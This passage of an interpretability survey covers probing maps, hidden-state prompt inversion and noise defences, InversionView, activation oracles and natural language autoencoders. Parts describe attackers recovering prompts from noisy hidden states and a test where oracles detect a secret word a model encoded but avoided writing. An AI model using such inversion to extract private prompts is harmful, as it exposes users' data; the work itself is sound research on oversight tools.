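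Another option is to allow non-linear maps but limit their complexity, though it is hard to decide where to set the limit. Researchers who use probes have faced the same question for years. They have tried penalising complex probes and measuring how much a probe can memorise, but according to Sutter and colleagues, they never settled the question.

Testing the map on new names is more promising because a lookup table should fail on them. But someone still has to decide which changes the map should handle, and a map might work on new names and fail on a new sentence structure. Another check, which takes little compute, is to train the same kind of map on a randomly initialised copy of the network. If that map also scores 100%, a score of 100% on the trained network is not evidence that it follows the algorithm.

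### Which directions the prediction needs

A hidden state can identify its prompt through directions that have little effect on the next word. Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, looked for such directions in ten language models with 124 million to 14.8 billion parameters. Bell took the last-token state at the middle layer and calculated which directions affect the model's loss most when the state changes slightly. Bell then split the state into the 128 most sensitive directions and all the others.

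Bell then replaced the state with only one of the two parts and ran the remaining layers. The table shows how much this changed the next-token probabilities, measured by the median Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 if they stay the same.

| Model | Numbers in the state | Only the 128 sensitive directions | Only the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 2.97 | 5.85 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 4.26 | 7.01 |
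| TinyLlama-1.1B | 2,048 | 3.05 | 0.006 |
| Phi-2 | 2,560 | 1.44 | 0.023 |
| Mistral-7B | 4,096 | 5.29 | 0.065 |
| Qwen3-14B | 5,120 | 10.54 | 0.201 |

In the newer models, removing the most sensitive directions barely changed the prediction. In GPT-2, it changed the prediction more than removing all the other directions did. This difference depends on how many directions are counted as most sensitive. With 32 instead of 128, GPT-2 Small behaved more like the newer models. Keeping only the sensitive directions gave a divergence of 5.18, while keeping only the rest gave 2.28.

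In a second experiment, Bell took 25 pairs of unrelated prompts in Mistral-7B and swapped parts of their states. When the sensitive part of prompt A's state was replaced with prompt B's, the model's top prediction stayed the same in 96% of cases. When the rest of the state was replaced instead, the top prediction stayed the same in only 12% of cases and changed to B's in 52%.

These comparisons are between sets of unequal size, because in Mistral-7B "the rest" covers 3,968 of the 4,096 directions. The sensitive directions are also poorly estimated in the largest models, where Bell used only 200 texts. The 128 directions from one set of texts captured 99% of the sensitivity in that set, but under 7% in another. In Mistral-7B, 128 random directions would capture about 3% on average. Removing almost any 128 directions might therefore be harmless, and removing random ones would be the natural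 control.

Bell also measured how much of the distance between neighbouring states lies in the 128 directions. If the differences pointed in random directions, the share would be about √(128/d), where d is the number of entries in the state, or 0.41 for GPT-2 Small and 0.18 for Mistral-7B. The measured shares closely matched this formula across the ten models, so the distances that identify a prompt are spread over the whole state rather than concentrated where the loss is sensitive.

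Together, these results suggest that one could recover information about the prompt from a part of the state that the prediction doesn't need. In Mistral-7B, the 128 directions hold about 18% of the distance between prompts, enough in principle to tell the prompts apart, yet swapping those directions hardly affects the next word. The model may still use that part of the state, because the same information may also be present in the rest, and later tokens can draw on the state through attention. Bell measured only the next-token prediction.

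### Why noise rarely hides only the prompt

If identifying information and useful information were in separate directions, adding noise to the identifying directions would hide the prompt without harming the prediction. Bell tried 1,536 combinations of Gaussian noise, model and layer. The attacker received the noisy state and 50,000 candidate prompts, and had to pick the correct prompt. No combination both preserved the model's top prediction at least half the time and limited the best attacker to a success rate of 50% or less. When the first requirement was lowered to 20%, still no combination passed. At 10%, three did, all in early layers of GPT-2 Small.

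For example, suppose a state has two numbers, p and q, that both differ for every prompt, but only p affects the prediction. Adding heavy noise to q leaves the prediction unchanged, but an attacker who knows about the noise can ignore q and identify the prompt from p. Adding noise to p prevents this but spoils the prediction.

Something similar happened in Mistral-7B, where Bell designed noise to confuse an attacker who compares plain distances. This attacker succeeded only 7% of the time, compared with 93% to 95% under simpler noise that harmed predictions equally. An attacker who accounted for the shape of the noise succeeded every time. This much noise already damaged the predictions badly, with an average KL divergence of about 7.

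Bell also proved that any Gaussian noise that keeps the harm to predictions within a fixed limit leaves some direction in which changes become easier to detect as the state gets larger. Real prompts might never differ in that direction, so the proof doesn't fully explain the 1,536 failures.

The conflict is avoidable in some architectures. Bell trained small transformers in which the output depends directly on only 64 or 128 of the 768 numbers in the state, with the others serving as memory. Noise could hide the prompt in such a model while preserving a moderate share of its predictions. However, these models were much worse at language modeling, with a loss of 5.80 to 6.08 compared with 4.23 for a standard design.

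### Inputs with nearly the same activation

The exact preimage of a hidden state usually contains one prompt, so it can't show what a component ignores. Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024), in *InversionView*, studied an approximate version instead. For an activation z, the ε-preimage is the set of inputs x for which

D(f(x), z) ≤ ε

Here f(x) is the activation that x produces at the same place in the network, D measures distance, and ε is a threshold. As with metamers, the activation strongly represents the information these inputs share, and is little affected by whatever varies among them. But InversionView looks for the kind of inputs the model ordinarily handles.

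Listing every possible input would take too long, so Huang and colleagues trained a small transformer as a decoder to generate inputs from activations. They added noise and randomness to get varied inputs, ran each one through the original network, and measured how far the resulting activation was from z. A poor decoder can therefore miss members of the set but can't add false ones.

They first studied a two-layer transformer that counts letters. Given "vvzccvczvvvzvcvc|v:", for example, it should answer 8. For a text with three g's, the activation early in the first layer was close to those of other texts where g was the letter to count, but it didn't clearly separate counts of 3 from counts of 4. After the layer's next step, only texts with three g's remained within the threshold. In the second layer, the activation the model uses to predict the answer still represented the count, but it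 hardly changed when g was replaced with another letter.

The state may still differ slightly between letters, and exact inversion could then recover the g. InversionView instead shows that the network has made the count prominent and the letter nearly irrelevant.

A transformer that adds three-digit numbers with 98% accuracy gave an even clearer result. The samples showed that some attention heads pass on the hundreds digits and another passes on the tens digits, which the model can use to work out whether to carry 1 into the hundreds. But the network didn't reliably pass on a carry that starts in the ones column. In 257 + 146, for example, the tens digits add up to 9, so the first digit of the answer depends on the ones digits. Huang and colleagues found that this gap explained all of the model's mistakes on the first digit. Recovering the full addition problem from a hidden state wouldn't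 have revealed the gap.

In both cases they checked their interpretation by replacing activations with those from other inputs and measuring the effect on the output. They also applied the method to 26 attention heads in GPT-2 Small that earlier researchers had linked to indirect object identification, and their interpretation differed from the earlier one for only three heads.

Huang and colleagues adjusted the threshold ε until the samples shared a recognisable concept, so someone who expects a certain concept could choose a value that makes it appear. The researcher must also choose suitable training inputs for the decoder. The largest model in the study was GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters.

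The distance measure can also hide information. The activations (100, 1) and (100, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.9998, so they would fall in the same ε-preimage for any ordinary threshold. An attention head that reads only the second number would treat them as opposites. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) therefore recommends dividing the activation into smaller groups of directions and examining the preimage of each group separately.

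### Asking a language model about an activation

Someone still has to work out what sampled similar inputs have in common. Some newer methods train a language model to describe an activation directly. *Activation Oracles* (2025) introduced one such design, in which a modified copy of the model under study receives the original model's activations and a written question, then answers in words. The training set had about 1 million examples, and training took 10 hours on one graphics processor for Qwen3-8B and the equivalent of 90 hours for Llama-3.3-70B.

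An oracle can give a correct answer without revealing anything about the model's reasoning. If it can reconstruct the prompt from the activation, it can answer by reading the prompt, as any other language model could. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, call this text inversion. The property that makes a state a reliable record of the prompt therefore also makes an oracle's answers harder to interpret. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) trained language models to write out the original prompt from activations, to show how much of it can be recovered from them.

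Bauer and colleagues tried to make text inversion less useful. They split a model's written reasoning in two, gave the oracle activations from the first part, and asked it questions about the second. Another model wrote these questions to be hard to answer from the text of the first part alone. Replacing one of the original training sets with these questions raised the oracle's score on their tests from 0.244 to 0.310, where guessing scores 0. Further changes, such as using activations from five layers, raised it to 0.435.

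The oracles still often invented details. In one test they had to name a secret word that the model encoded but avoided writing, and they were right 46.6% of the time. When Bauer and colleagues asked ten times and kept only answers on which at least eight attempts agreed, 94.3% of those answers were right, but only about a fifth of the cases produced one. Agreement also doesn't rule out text inversion, since all ten attempts can rely on the same reconstructed text.

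An oracle's failure to mention a concept is equally hard to interpret. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between a concept's presence in an activation and an oracle's ability to put it into words, and describes fine-tuned oracles that miss particular concepts. Many answers are also too vague to check, including about half of the free-text answers in a test on safety questions cited in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026).

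### Descriptions that lead back to the activation

Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in 2026, need no prepared questions or answers. One language model, the verbalizer, writes a description z of an activation h. Another, the reconstructor, reads only the description and produces an activation R(z). Training adjusts both models to reduce

‖h − R(z)‖²

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that a text description replaces the compressed code of an ordinary autoencoder. The verbalizer, which writes the description, is trained by reinforcement learning and receives a higher reward when the reconstruction error is smaller. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) describes reconstruction as a way to assess how much of the original state the text retains.

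*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applies this design to single-token activations from layer 24 of Qwen3-8B. One test checks whether the descriptions of English essays, by writers who each have one of nine native languages, reveal the writer's native language. Knowing that language could help a model predict the next word, although its training as an assistant probably didn't teach it to mention the language.

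A low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee a true description. According to *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions made false claims about the text the model had read, and that training didn't reduce the rate of these claims. A false detail can remain if it barely affects the reconstructed activation, or even if it improves the reconstruction. For example, describing a violin concert as a cello concert might lead to almost the same activation.

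A true description may also leave out what the model does with the information. Both parts of the autoencoder start as copies of the model under study, so a good paraphrase of the prompt may be enough to produce a similar activation. The reconstruction error would then be low even if the description omitted the next step in the model's reasoning.

One could test a description of the model's reasoning by editing it. If the description is that the model is about to answer in French, one can change "French" to "German", reconstruct the activation from the edited description, insert it into the model and see which language the model answers in. This answer should be compared with the one produced using an activation reconstructed from the unedited description, because reconstruction itself introduces errors that may change the output.
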